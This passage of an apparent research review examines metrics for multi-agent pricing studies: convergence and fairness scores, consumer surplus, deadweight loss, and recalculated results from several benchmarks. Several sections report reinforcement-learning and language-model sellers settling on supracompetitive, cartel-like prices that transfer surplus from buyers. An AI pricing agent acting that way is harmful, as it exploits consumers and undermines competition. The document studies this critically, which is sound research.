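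A different denominator could explain this. The standard deviation of four prices can be as much as 1.73 times their mean, so a score of 1 − σ/m could be close to zero or negative. Alternatively, σ and M may have come from different sets of prices. The published results don't show which explanation, if either, is right.

The other four values, from 0.8745 to 0.9761, are possible under the formula. But if the same code calculated all eight values, these four don't have their stated meaning either. For example, 0.9761 may not mean that the standard deviation among the rule-following sellers was 2.4% of the highest price.

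Jain's index still supports a rough division into two groups. The four markets with impossible convergence values have indices between 0.53 and 0.70, while the other four are at 0.88 or above. The sellers began with identical products and prices, and demand barely responded to price, so large differences in revenue probably came mostly from differences in price. The ranking within the low group is less reliable, because the market of MADDPG and MADQN sellers has the most unequal revenue of all eight markets but the highest convergence value in that group.

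Even when calculated correctly, the score is easy to misread because its values fall only in the upper part of the scale from 0 to 1. Sellers charging 1.50 and 1.90 score 0.89, although one price is 27% higher than the other. The agents in Calvano et al. choose prices between 1.43 and 1.97, where no pair of prices scores below 0.86.

### How long settling takes

Settling times depend on which kind of convergence a study measures. In their tournament of seven learning algorithms, Bichler and colleagues measured convergence to a competitive benchmark. They divided each run into blocks of 10,000 periods and counted it as settled from the point after which the average price in every block stayed no more than half a price step above 0.126, the highest competitive price. By this definition, the pair of UCB agents whose price ended at 0.343 had not settled, however steady that price was.

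Markets of bandit learners, which learn only from their own profits, took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle. Prices were competitive within the first 10,000 periods when both sellers used an algorithm that learns from the rival's observed price. The median time was 50,000 periods when only one seller used such an algorithm, and 600,000 when neither did.

Frick tested whether soft actor-critic, a newer method, could reach high prices faster than Q-learning. Pairs of soft actor-critic agents competed in the reference market and could choose any price in a continuous range. These agents use neural networks, so each observation also changes their estimates for similar prices, whereas a Q-learning agent updates a single table entry. Soft actor-critic agents also learn where to experiment more or less. In some runs they reached stable supracompetitive prices within about 50,000 periods,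 compared with roughly a million for Q-learning.

If agents change prices once an hour, 50,000 periods take just under six years, and the 850,000 periods of Calvano and colleagues' mid-range sessions take 97 years. At one change a minute, they take about five weeks and 19 months, respectively. But each period has to be long enough for buyers to respond, or the agent cannot learn what its price earned.

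These figures don't measure the same thing, because Frick chose the 50,000 periods in advance. The agents keep some randomness in their prices by design, so waiting for prices to stop changing would not work. Frick instead examined how the agents behaved at the end of each run, with learning and randomness switched off. None of the runs ended in a price cycle.

It is less clear whether the strategies had settled. Frick repeated Calvano and colleagues' test of a one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 41% of tests after 10,000 periods, 29% after 30,000 and 36% after 50,000. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so there is no clear trend, although Frick reports the same pattern in longer runs.

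The faster agents also reached a less profitable outcome, capturing on average about 30% of the gap between one-shot Nash and joint-monopoly profits, compared with about 85% for Calvano and colleagues' agents.

PPO, another method Frick tried, was faster still and captured more than 80% of the gap in about 5,000 periods. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, which a competitor could easily exploit. Fast convergence is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to respond to its rivals.

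### Whether a settled price belongs to an agent or a pair

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether a Q-learning agent that charges high prices against one rival would do the same against another. They used their 1,024 trained pairs of agents. About 60% of the pairs had settled at fixed prices, and the others moved in cycles.

Some form of repetition was inevitable because both agents follow fixed tables, so each of the 225 possible situations always leads to the same next one. Within 225 periods the pair must return to a situation it has already been in and then repeat the same sequence forever. This would happen even if the tables contained random numbers.

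Training makes a pair more likely to end up in the same place wherever it starts. The fixed prices or cycle that a pair eventually reaches are called an attractor. A pair can have several attractors, and its starting situation determines which one it reaches. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs (89%), all 225 starting situations led to the same attractor, while pairs with random tables had an average of 3.4 attractors. Calvano and colleagues similarly found that 92% of sessions reached the same long-run prices from every starting point. After a forced price change, trained pairs that returned to their earlier prices took about 5 periods on average, compared with 14 for random pairs.

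For most trained pairs, the settled price depends on the training run but not on the starting prices. The normalised price index had a standard deviation of 0.184 across pairs, or about 0.08 in price.

Each pair of Frick's agents had either one or two resting points. In one example with two, the agents returned to a high price after a small, brief price cut, but a larger brief cut moved them permanently to a price near the one-shot Nash level.

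Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next matched agents from separate training runs, still with learning switched off. Across 2,000 random matchings, the average normalised price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, meaning the average price fell from about 1.775 to 1.53. In 7.4% of matchings, prices were below the one-shot Nash level.

The index still fell to 0.138 when the two agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price. Each agent had learned to keep a high price only in the situations that it and its original partner usually reached. A new partner's responses led to other situations, where the agent had little useful experience. The index was similarly low against nine fixed strategies, averaging 0.155. The highest average for any one strategy was 0.22, against a seller that always charged the monopoly price.

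The high price in these experiments therefore depends on the two agents having trained together. A firm that tests a pricing agent only against its training partner may greatly overestimate what the agent will earn against other rivals. For a competition authority, the result suggests that replacing one seller's agent would lower prices, at least at first.

The effect may not last if the agents keep learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount that Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired their agents and let them continue learning. The agents' share of the profit gap fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The initial falls in the two studies are consistent, because two sellers who both charge 1.53 capture roughly 20% of the gap. Lower prices that lasted 20,000 periods would benefit buyers for more than two years if prices changed hourly,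 but for only two weeks if they changed every minute.

### The number of prices to choose from

The price that agents settle on also depends on how many prices they can choose from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs of agents for each number of prices, keeping the price range and the 2 million periods of training the same.

| Available prices | Entries in each agent's table | Normalised price index |
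|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

They attribute the decline to the amount of experience available for each entry. An agent updates one entry per period, so with 15 prices each entry receives an average of about 590 updates. With 200 prices, at least three-quarters of the entries receive none.

The results for 100 and 200 prices may therefore provide little evidence about coordination. Calvano and colleagues set the initial table entries to the profits an agent would expect against a rival that chooses prices at random. The best price against such a rival is about 1.58, which has an index of 0.23. If the agents in the later study started the same way, they would charge about this much before learning anything.

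This would also explain why the results hardly varied between pairs when there were 100 or 200 prices. The standard deviation of the index was below 0.003 in those cases, compared with 0.13 with 15 prices. A fairer comparison would give the agents the same number of updates per entry, which would take about 4.7 billion periods for 200 prices.

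## What buyers gain or lose

Sellers' prices can converge on 1.473 or on 1.925, and a convergence score looks the same in both cases. Consumer surplus measures how much worse the higher price is for buyers. Someone who would have paid up to 2.10 for a product and gets it for 1.473 has a surplus of 0.627, and someone who buys nothing has a surplus of zero.

Total welfare is consumer surplus plus seller profit. The price cancels out because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays, so total welfare changes only when what people buy changes. It falls when a high price stops someone from buying a product worth more to them than it costs to supply, or when a price difference leads them to buy the product they like less. This lost value is called deadweight loss.

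### Surplus under logit demand

In the reference market, consumer surplus is

CS = 0.25 × ln[exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The bracket is the denominator of the demand formula. Buyers have different tastes, and each picks whichever option is best for them (product 1, product 2 or nothing). With the spread of tastes that produces logit demand, the average value of the best option is 0.25 times the logarithm of the bracket, plus a constant that the formula leaves out. If neither product were on sale, only the 1 would remain in the bracket and CS would be zero, so CS measures what buyers gain from being able to buy the products.

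When both sellers charge 1.473, each exponential is 8.24, the bracket is 17.47 and CS is 0.715. At the cartel price of 1.925, the bracket is 3.70 and CS is 0.327. Buyers lose 0.388, over half their surplus. The sellers together gain 0.229, and the remaining 0.159 is deadweight loss.

The difference comes from the people who stop buying. The 73% who still buy at the higher price each pay 0.452 more, which moves 0.330 from buyers to sellers. Another 21% stop buying and lose the 0.058 of surplus they had at the lower price, while sellers lose the 0.101 of profit they had earned from these buyers.

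Deadweight loss depends on the price used as the baseline. Compared with the one-shot Nash price, the cartel reduces total welfare by 13.7%, the same figure Bichler and colleagues report for this market. Compared with a price equal to cost, where total welfare is highest at 1.176, the cartel reduces it by 14.8% and the Nash price reduces it by 1.2%.

Consumer surplus (CS) can be high even when sellers are losing money. If both sellers charged 0.50, the price at which competing revenue-maximisers settle, CS would be 1.674, more than twice its value at the Nash price, but the sellers would lose 0.499 between them. Total welfare would be 1.174, slightly higher than at the Nash price, so an analyst needs to report profit separately to show that the sellers would go out of business.

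### Identical goods

In the winner-takes-all market of Bichler and colleagues' tournament, all 1,000 buyers buy at any price up to 0.36. Because each unit costs 0.10 to supply, total welfare is 260 at every such price. Consumer surplus is 1,000 times the difference between 0.36 and the lower of the two prices.

At 0.126, the highest competitive price, buyers get 234 and sellers 26. At 0.343, where the pair of UCB agents ended, buyers get 17 and sellers 243. Neither price causes deadweight loss. If both prices rose above 0.36, nobody would buy and the total surplus of 260 would be lost.

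Total welfare therefore cannot be used to tell competition from a cartel in this market. Consumer surplus falls in a straight line as the lower price rises, so it can be calculated from the average of that price over time, even if prices cycle. Across the tournament, buyers kept 91% of the 260 in the 21 markets without a UCB agent and 78% in the seven markets with one.

### Three markets compared

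The table shows the main measures for three versions of the reference market. In market A both sellers always charge the one-shot Nash price, and in market B both always charge the joint-monopoly price. In market C one seller charges 1.40 and the other 1.60, and they swap prices every period. Money amounts are totals per period.

| Measure | A: both at 1.473 | B: both at 1.925 | C: 1.40 and 1.60, swapping |
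|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.389 | 1.405 | 1.376 |
| Seller profit | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.435 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 | 0.708 |
| Total welfare | 1.161 | 1.002 | 1.143 |
| Deadweight loss, measured from A | 0 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Jain's index for profit, per period | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Price dispersion | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Mean price change | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Hazenberg and colleagues' "Nash proximity" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
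| One-shot NashConv | 0 | 0.148 | 0.036 |

Buyers fare worst in B. Buyers in C have more than twice as much surplus and are only 1% worse off than buyers in A. B is also the worst market by NashConv, because each seller there could gain a lot by cutting its price. Measures of evenness, steadiness and price agreement show no difference between A and B, and they rank C last.

The average price paid is not a reliable substitute for consumer surplus here. Buyers in C pay 1.462 on average, slightly less than buyers in A, but their surplus is also slightly lower. Some of them switch to the cheaper product although they prefer the other one, and those who don't switch pay 1.60.

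Buyers still do better in C than they would if both sellers always charged 1.50, C's average posted price. Consumer surplus would then be 0.690, because nobody could save money by switching sellers. The formula does not account for predictability, which is one advantage of a steady price.

### A "social welfare" score without buyers

Hazenberg and colleagues calculate social welfare as total revenue times (1 − Gini), which leaves out what buyers gain and what the goods cost to supply. Per period, the formula gives 1.389 for market A, 1.405 for B and 1.155 for C. Market B, the cartel, scores highest even though its total welfare is the lowest of the three.

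The cartel's lead over A is small because many buyers in the reference market leave when prices rise. Few would leave in Hazenberg and colleagues' simulation, where a 1% price rise reduces sales by 0.072% (an elasticity of −0.072). If every seller doubled its prices and the elasticity stayed the same, sales would fall by about 5% and "social welfare" would rise by 90%. Buyers would lose the equivalent of 97% of their original spending.

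The study's own revenue figures show how far the formula can go wrong. The four MADQN sellers averaged £997,669 each, and the four rule-following sellers averaged £22,817. If one MADQN seller had taken all of its market's revenue, the most unequal division possible, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.75 and the market would have scored £997,669. That is still nearly 11 times the highest score the rule-following market could get, even though some of the MADQN sellers' revenue came simply from higher prices.

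The published results do not include these scores. They include a "welfare fairness" column with values between 0 and 1, but give no formula for it. The MADQN market comes last in that column, at 0.44.

A sound welfare measure can include revenue if it also counts the payer's loss. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. It defines welfare as the bidders' gains plus the auctioneer's revenue. If the winner values the prompt at 10 and pays 7, it gains 3 and the auctioneer gets 7, for a total of 10, which would be the same at any other price.

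Trivedi and colleagues also leave out the end user, but they state their assumption that the user values the answer at exactly what it costs them and so gains nothing. Hazenberg and colleagues' formula counts a payment as a gain to the seller but not as a loss to anyone.

### The data behind the number

Revenue can be calculated from sales receipts, but consumer surplus also depends on what people would have bought at other prices, including prices that no seller has ever charged. To estimate it, the analyst needs prices, quantities and an estimate of how many people considered buying but didn't. Prices must also have varied for reasons unrelated to demand. For example, if hotels charge more on busy nights, high prices will seem to attract guests in the raw records.

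The analyst then fits a demand curve, and its shape can matter more than the data. Even if the analyst knows exactly how sales in market A respond to a small rise in both prices, a straight-line demand curve with the same price, sales and slope gives a consumer surplus of 2.06, almost three times the logit figure of 0.715. The two curves agree near a price of 1.473 but differ further away. At a price of 2.50, 72% of people would still buy under the straight-line curve, compared with 21% under logit demand.

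Changes in surplus are much less sensitive to the model. If the analyst has also observed market B and draws a straight line through both points, the estimated surplus is 0.94 in A and 0.56 in B. Both levels are too high, but the estimated loss from the cartel is 0.378, close to the logit figure of 0.388. The loss depends only on demand between the two observed prices, while each level depends on demand at all higher prices. Studies of pricing agents are therefore more reliable when they report the change in consumer surplus from a benchmark price than when they report its level.

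Hazenberg and colleagues could have reported the change in consumer surplus for prices between half and two and a half times the recorded ones, the range over which they tested their demand model. The level of consumer surplus cannot be calculated this way, because it would be infinite if demand kept an elasticity of −0.072 at every higher price.

Adding up surplus treats a pound as worth the same to everyone, whatever the demand model, so a price rise that moves 10 pounds from a poor buyer to a wealthy seller leaves total welfare unchanged.

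### Measuring payoffs directly

Experimenters can avoid fitting a demand curve by assigning each buyer a value. In Struski and colleagues' trading experiment with language models, the 11 buyers and 11 sellers each had a private limit, and the limits on each side ran from 0.75 to 3.25 dollars in steps of 0.25. If all trades happen at the benchmark price of 2.00, the gains total 7.50, split equally between buyers and sellers. At 2.20, the buyers with the five highest limits would still trade and the total would still be 7.50, but buyers would get only 2.75 of it.

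Direct measurement is especially useful when quality varies. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for expert services, such as car repair, in which only the expert knows what the customer needs. Four experts competed for four customers, and the language model GPT-5.1 played all eight roles.

Each customer had a small or a large problem, with equal probability. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6. The researchers gave the experts one of three objectives or none, and ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each version. The table shows the markets where customers could neither recognise an expert from earlier rounds nor verify the treatment. The human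 results come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Experts | Price paid | Large problems given the cheap treatment | Expert's payoff per round | Customer's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.35 | 73% | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 4.66 | 100% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 3.95 | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness to the customer | 4.37 | 2% | −0.01 | 5.55 |
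| GPT-5.1, maximise joint payoff | 3.43 | 6% | −0.82 | 6.23 |

The self-interested experts charged less than the fairness-minded ones, but their customers earned less than half as much, because the cheap treatment left large problems unsolved. Comparing prices alone would therefore have made the self-interested market look better for customers.

The customers in the second and third rows may have had an unusually large share of small problems, which would have raised their payoffs. If they did, the advantage of fairness-minded experts is larger than the table suggests. The prices customers paid and how often they stayed out imply that, if half of the problems were large, they should have averaged about 1.2 per round with self-interested experts and about 0.6 with experts that had no objective. The same calculation closely reproduces the human figure and the last two rows.

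The last row has the same weakness as prices below cost, because part of the customers' gain came from the experts' losses. Experts who maximised the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost money. Human experts received 1.6 in any round without a customer, which raises their average payoff relative to the language models'.

Buyers can also lose surplus gradually. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), language models bid for both buyers and sellers of energy, and surplus moved steadily from buyers to sellers. The buyers kept accepting worse terms because a small gain was better than a failed trade. A short test would therefore have understated their eventual loss. When simpler learners bid instead, sellers' surplus levelled off after about 40 episodes and buyers' surplus stayed roughly constant.

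### Fairness between buyers

A market's total consumer surplus does not show how the gains are divided among buyers. To compare groups of buyers, Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018) applied Jain's index to the average price each group paid in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*. They used a form of Q-learning to train a single seller to quote prices to four simulated groups. Group 1 would usually accept prices up to about 7.7 and group 2 up to about 3.9. Group 3 was more likely to accept a higher price, as if price indicated quality, and group 4 accepted half of all offers whatever the price.

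The ordinary index rises when the same amount is added to every price, so the seller could appear fairer by charging everyone more. Maestre and colleagues therefore replaced each group's average price with the amount by which it falls below the highest price allowed. If the highest price is 10, average prices of 7 and 9 score 0.98 on the ordinary index but 0.80 on the modified one, while prices of 1 and 3 score 0.80 on the ordinary index and 0.98 on the modified one. The modified index penalises a difference between groups' prices more when prices are high, but it still gives a perfect score if every group pays 9.

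The agent's reward combined a target for price with a target for fairness.

| What the reward included | Average price for groups 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fairness score | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 | 0.62 | 2,485 |
| Price, and a fairness target of 0.75 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 | 0.76 | 2,249 |
| Price, and a fairness target of 0.90 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 | 0.88 | 2,031 |
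| Fairness only | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 | 0.99 | 995 |

Raising the fairness score from 0.62 to 0.88 cost the seller 18% of its revenue, and near-perfect equality cost 60%. Maestre and colleagues conclude that a company can choose how to balance fairness and revenue.

Equalising prices made the benefits to groups 1 and 2 less equal, though. The study doesn't report consumer surplus, but we can estimate it for these groups from their acceptance curves and average prices. When the agent pursued price alone, the two groups had almost the same surplus per customer, about 1.9 and 2.0, although group 1 paid nearly three times as much. When it pursued fairness alone, the figures were about 5.0 and 1.2. Group 1 was much better off, while group 2, the group least willing to pay, faced a higher price. Consumer surplus has no meaningful value for groups 3 and 4, because their demand never falls as the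 price rises.

This conflict also arises outside the simulation. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) cites a proof by Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei that a seller cannot, in general, equalise prices, demand, consumer surplus and non-buyers' outcomes across groups all at once. Researchers studying fair pricing therefore have to choose which of these matters most. The paper prioritises demand, meaning that similar shares of each group should buy, because it focuses on education, credit and healthcare, where being priced out does the most harm.

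Equal prices do not guarantee equal access either. In the fairness-only version of Maestre and colleagues' experiment, almost everyone in group 1 would accept the average price, compared with about 76% of group 2. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026) makes the same point about services that become congested, where groups also differ in how long they will wait before giving up. Its method adjusts both the price and the number of people admitted, and requires the seller to stay within a fairness limit at all times. Under such a limit, the revenue-maximizing price does not always rise with demand.

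Unfair prices can also result from poor demand estimates, since a seller with little data on one customer group may misjudge what its members will pay. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) compares fairness rules for estimation accuracy, prices and demand. Some require equal treatment of two customer groups, and others prioritize the worse-off group. It measures each rule's effect on profit, consumer surplus and their sum, which can show whether a rule makes groups more equal by leaving everyone worse off.

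Maestre and colleagues' agent had no competitors, so it could give up revenue without losing customers to a rival. If only one of several sellers adopts fairer prices, rivals may undercut it in its most profitable customer group. The 2025 paper on risk-based pricing addresses this by adding a regulator that changes competing firms' incentives until fairer prices are in their own interest.

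## How revenue-maximising agents scored in published tests

Two benchmark studies tested learning agents in simulated shops. In one, the types of agent that earned more divided their income much less evenly. In the other, the two most profitable methods also divided income most evenly. Two studies from October 2026 add evidence on language models.

### Four sellers in a giftware market

Hazenberg and colleagues gave four sellers the same five products, costs and starting prices. In each episode, the sellers set prices weekly for 104 weeks. Each experiment ran for 30 episodes, and the revenue figures are averages over all the episodes of eight independent runs.

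A demand model determined how much each seller sold. The researchers trained it on a British online giftware retailer's records from 2009 to 2011, using 21 weekly features for each product, including price, season and recent sales. The model explained 74% of the variation in weekly sales on data kept back from training, and an average of 59% across repeated tests on different parts of the data.

The rule-following sellers used five common retail rules: a fixed markup, a price 1 to 5% below the competitors' average, a price anchored to past sales, a response to recent demand, and a seasonal pattern. MADQN and QMIX agents chose from discrete price changes between −10% and +10%, while MADDPG agents chose from a continuous range. The table shows markets where all four sellers were of the same type.

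| Four sellers of one type | Average revenue per seller | Jain's index | Price volatility | Market-share volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | £22,817 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0 points |
| MADDPG | £89,861 | 0.88 | 0.052 | 9.5 points |
| QMIX | £393,121 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 17.5 points |
| MADQN | £997,669 | 0.58 | 0.085 | 22.4 points |

Each increase in revenue comes with less even income and less stable prices. The MADQN sellers had an average fairness index of 0.58, which in a market of four means the top seller takes between 46% and 62% of all revenue. At 0.42, the lower end of the study's ± range, the top seller takes between 72% and 76%. So in some runs one seller probably took most of the revenue, although all four started in the same position.

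### Why revenue rose 44-fold

The MADQN and QMIX agents could raise their prices freely mainly because customers in the demand model hardly react to prices, with a fitted elasticity of −0.072. Hazenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the agents probably could not have raised prices as freely in markets such as groceries or travel.

The MADQN sellers earned 44 times as much as the rule-following ones. If the elasticity stayed at −0.072 at every price and the whole gain came from higher prices, revenue would grow in proportion to the price raised to the power 0.928. A 44-fold gain would then require prices 59 times as high, such as £118 for a mug that had cost £2, and sales would fall by only a quarter.

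No real shop could do this, and the demand model is not evidence that one could. At two and a half times the recorded prices, the highest level the researchers tested, revenue would be only about 2.3 times its original level. The model consists of decision trees, which predict the same sales for every price beyond the range of their training data, so an agent that keeps raising its price beyond that range loses no more customers.

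Prices may not explain the whole gain. The average MADQN price moved by 3.6% a week. If every move were upward, a price would end the episode at 37 times its starting level but average only about ten times that level over the episode. A 44-fold gain would then require some sellers to have raised prices much faster than average, prices to have carried over between episodes, or sales to have grown. Sales could have grown because the model predicts each week's demand partly from earlier weeks. The study does not report the final prices or quantities needed to tell which of these happened.

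Buyers' weak response to price also explains why sellers' prices could move so far apart. In the reference market, a seller that charges much more than its rival loses most of its buyers, which pulls prices back together. In the giftware market, the expensive seller keeps its buyers and collects more from each. Its market share therefore grows through higher prices rather than more units sold, because the study measures share by revenue.

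MADQN agents learn separately, so their training does not encourage them to set a common price. QMIX is meant to train agents jointly, but the study's diagram shows it combining the values of one seller's products. If the program matched the diagram, the four QMIX sellers also learned separately, which would fit their low index of 0.70.

Chance may also have strongly affected these scores. With the published settings, MADQN and QMIX agents chose actions at random about 93% of the time, averaged over the experiment, so their revenue mostly reflects agents still in training. The study gives no margin of error for revenue, so it is unclear how much of the gap between MADQN and QMIX comes from the methods.

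MADDPG's price-setting network had a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of MADQN's, so MADDPG's lower revenue may reflect slower learning as much as a more cautious method. A real firm could choose its agent's learning rate strategically. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) prove in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* that in some markets firms earn more from agents that learn slowly, because an agent that cuts its price quickly makes its rival's agent cut sooner.

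Another score in the study, the "revenue optimality gap", is the shortfall from the highest revenue observed in the experiment. Rule-following sellers score a perfect 0 although they earned the least, presumably because their revenue never varies. The MADQN sellers' gap of 0.71 implies that the best observed revenue was about 3.4 times the average. A high gap indicates erratic results and does not show how far an agent was from the best possible price.

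### Mixed markets and revenue figures that do not reconcile

The study also combined different types of seller.

| Sellers | Average revenue | Jain's index | Price volatility | Market-share volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MADDPG, three rule-following | £75,734 | 0.990 | 0.050 | 1.1 points |
| One MADQN, three rule-following | £945,045 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.7 points |
| Two MADDPG, two QMIX | £213,682 | 0.64 | 0.068 | 16.4 points |
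| Two MADDPG, two MADQN | £709,224 | 0.53 | 0.069 | 16.9 points |

Combining high earners with low earners is enough to explain the low index in the last row, because it makes income uneven even if neither type changes its behaviour. If each seller had earned what its type earned in a market of its own, the index would have been 0.59.

The second row is much harder to explain. If £945,045 is the average for all four sellers, an index of 0.999 means that even the lowest earner took about £896,000. The rule-following sellers would then have earned 39 times as much alongside one MADQN agent as they did among themselves. A seller that undercuts the average price could raise its price when a rival did, but one with a fixed markup could not.

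The figure may be the MADQN agent's revenue alone. The reported volatility of 0.083 supports this reading, because it is almost the same as in the market of four MADQN agents, and three steady sellers should have lowered an average. But if the other three had earned their usual £22,817, Jain's index would have been 0.29.

The first row has a similar problem. Four sellers averaging £75,734 would earn £302,936 between them, but the text gives the market's total revenue as £628,016.

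Hazenberg and colleagues conclude from the high index and low market-share volatility that rule-following sellers can restrain a learning agent. The revenue figures don't support this for MADQN, which earned £945,045 alongside rule-following sellers, only 5% less than MADQN agents averaged when competing with each other. Until someone reconciles the tables, the results from the four markets with a single type of seller are safer evidence.

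### The evidence for a trade-off

The researchers describe a trade-off in which learning agents gain revenue but lose fairness and stability. They tested only the revenue part of this claim for statistical significance. For each learning method, they paired the four learning agents with the four rule-following sellers and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs and ranks of the differences within pairs. The result was p = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

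With only four differences, the two-sided p-value could not have been below 0.125, however much more the learning agents earned. If the two types of seller really earned the same, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 16 equally likely patterns of signs. In the most extreme outcome, all four differences have the same sign. This happens in two of the 16 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16.

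Hazenberg and colleagues correctly blame the small sample and suggest testing more agents. With six pairs, the p-value could reach 0.031. But adding sellers to one market would not provide independent evidence, because each seller's income depends on the others' prices, so the natural unit of analysis is the run. If each market were run eight times and the difference always had the same sign, the p-value would be 0.008.

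There is stronger evidence that MADQN sellers share revenue less evenly than rule-following ones. Their index of 0.58 ± 0.16 over eight runs is far below the rule-following sellers' 0.99, if the ± figure is the standard deviation between runs.

A general link between revenue and unevenness is less certain. Among the four markets with one type of seller, higher revenue always came with a lower Jain's index, but four unrelated pairs would show that pattern by chance once in 24 times. Across all eight markets, the rank correlation between revenue and the index is −0.40. Eight unrelated pairs would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a third of the time. The main exception is the market with one MADQN agent, which has the second-highest revenue and the highest index, although its figures are the least reliable.

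### Three sellers with a different result

In Amma's benchmark, the two most profitable methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, divided profit among the sellers much more evenly than the independent learners did. Three sellers set monthly prices within 30% of a reference price for two simulated years. The demand model came from retail records for 50 best-selling products. Each method had ten training runs of 400 episodes.

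| Method | Jain's index | Gini coefficient | Average profit | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| MADDPG | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| MAPPO | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

A fourth method, MASAC, never learned to make a profit. Its index of 0.17 is out of range because the formula was applied to losses.

The independent learners, a version of MADDPG without the shared critic, had the lowest profit and the least even division of the three methods. The ranking is uncertain because MAPPO's leads are smaller than the gaps that chance alone would typically produce. MAPPO led MADDPG by 0.12, but with ten runs each and a standard deviation of about 0.7, the typical chance gap is about 0.3. MAPPO led the independent learners by 0.29, where the typical chance gap is about 0.4. Amma describes MAPPO as both the most profitable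 and consistently stable, but MADDPG's profit varied slightly less between runs.

The Jain's indices of MAPPO and MADDPG differ by only 0.02, though Amma sees a trade-off between profit and fairness in choosing between them. Income was much more uneven among the high earners in the other benchmark, probably because the markets differed. Amma divides sales among the sellers with a formula that favours the cheaper ones. If the formula uses prices relative to the reference price, a seller that undercuts its rival by a tenth of that price sells 2.7 times as much. A seller that raises its price therefore loses customers, and the 30% limit restricts how far the price can rise. The giftware sellers in the other benchmark faced neither constraint.

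Amma's agents may also have been revenue-maximisers in practice, because the study sets unit cost at 70% of the selling price. Read literally, this means that a seller's cost rises with its price and its profit is always 30% of revenue. If Amma meant 70% of the reference price, the lowest price a seller could charge would equal its cost. Neither reading allows a loss on positive sales, yet MASAC's average profit was slightly negative. The random noise added to demand may have pushed simulated sales below zero, or Amma may have rescaled profit before reporting it.

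### Competition or a cartel

Amma states the agents' goal in two ways that lead to very different markets. In one passage, each seller aims to maximise its own profit. Another passage gives a "global objective", the discounted average of all sellers' profits.

With a fixed number of sellers, maximising average profit also maximises total profit, so an agent trained on the average is trained to act as a cartel would. In the reference market, that would raise the price from 1.473 to 1.925 and leave Jain's index at 1. A method that learned this goal would therefore score as more profitable and equally fair, even though buyers would lose over half their surplus.

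The description of the methods doesn't make clear whether the agents maximised individual or joint profit. Each seller receives its own reward, and MADDPG has a separate critic for each seller, which suggests individual profit. MAPPO uses a single value network for all three sellers, which would suit a shared reward better. However, sellers trained with a shared critic can still maximise individual profit, because the critic can use information about all the sellers to estimate the value of a price to one of them.

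The high scores for MAPPO and MADDPG are consistent with either healthy competition or collusion. Prices would help to distinguish the two, but Amma reports neither price levels nor the Nash and joint-monopoly benchmarks for this market.

### How language models receive market information

Language-model sellers are usually given their goal in words, but the rest of the system can be designed in different ways. Bichler and colleagues varied the information given to the model and how it responds, in tests that mostly used Gemini 3 Flash.

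The raw-history agent sets one price each period after reading the prices and results of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. The summary agent reads a table of how well each of its own prices has performed, then gives a probability for each of 21 prices. A program draws the agent's prices from those probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods. Both kinds of agent also keep written notes from one decision to the next.

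The two designs produced very different prices in the winner-takes-all market described earlier, where unit cost is 0.10 and no buyer pays more than 0.36. Pairs of raw-history agents ended with an average market price of 0.322, which left buyers 15% of the total surplus. Pairs of summary agents ended at 0.113, which left buyers 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers started with pairs of raw-history agents in the reference market and changed one or more features. Each row averages five runs. For comparison, consumer surplus is 0.715 at the one-shot Nash price and 0.327 at the joint-monopoly price.

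| Change to the raw-history agent | Average price | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 0.337 | 12.9% |
| Picks from 21 listed prices | 1.95 | 0.312 | 15.1% |
| Gives probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.94 | 0.318 | 15.2% |
| Cannot see the rival's price | 1.73 | 0.496 | 6.1% |
| Reads a summary instead of the raw history | 1.71 | 0.507 | 5.1% |
| Reads a summary and cannot see the rival's price | 1.61 | 0.592 | 2.5% |
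| As above, but gives probabilities every 50 periods | 1.53 | 0.661 | 0.8% |

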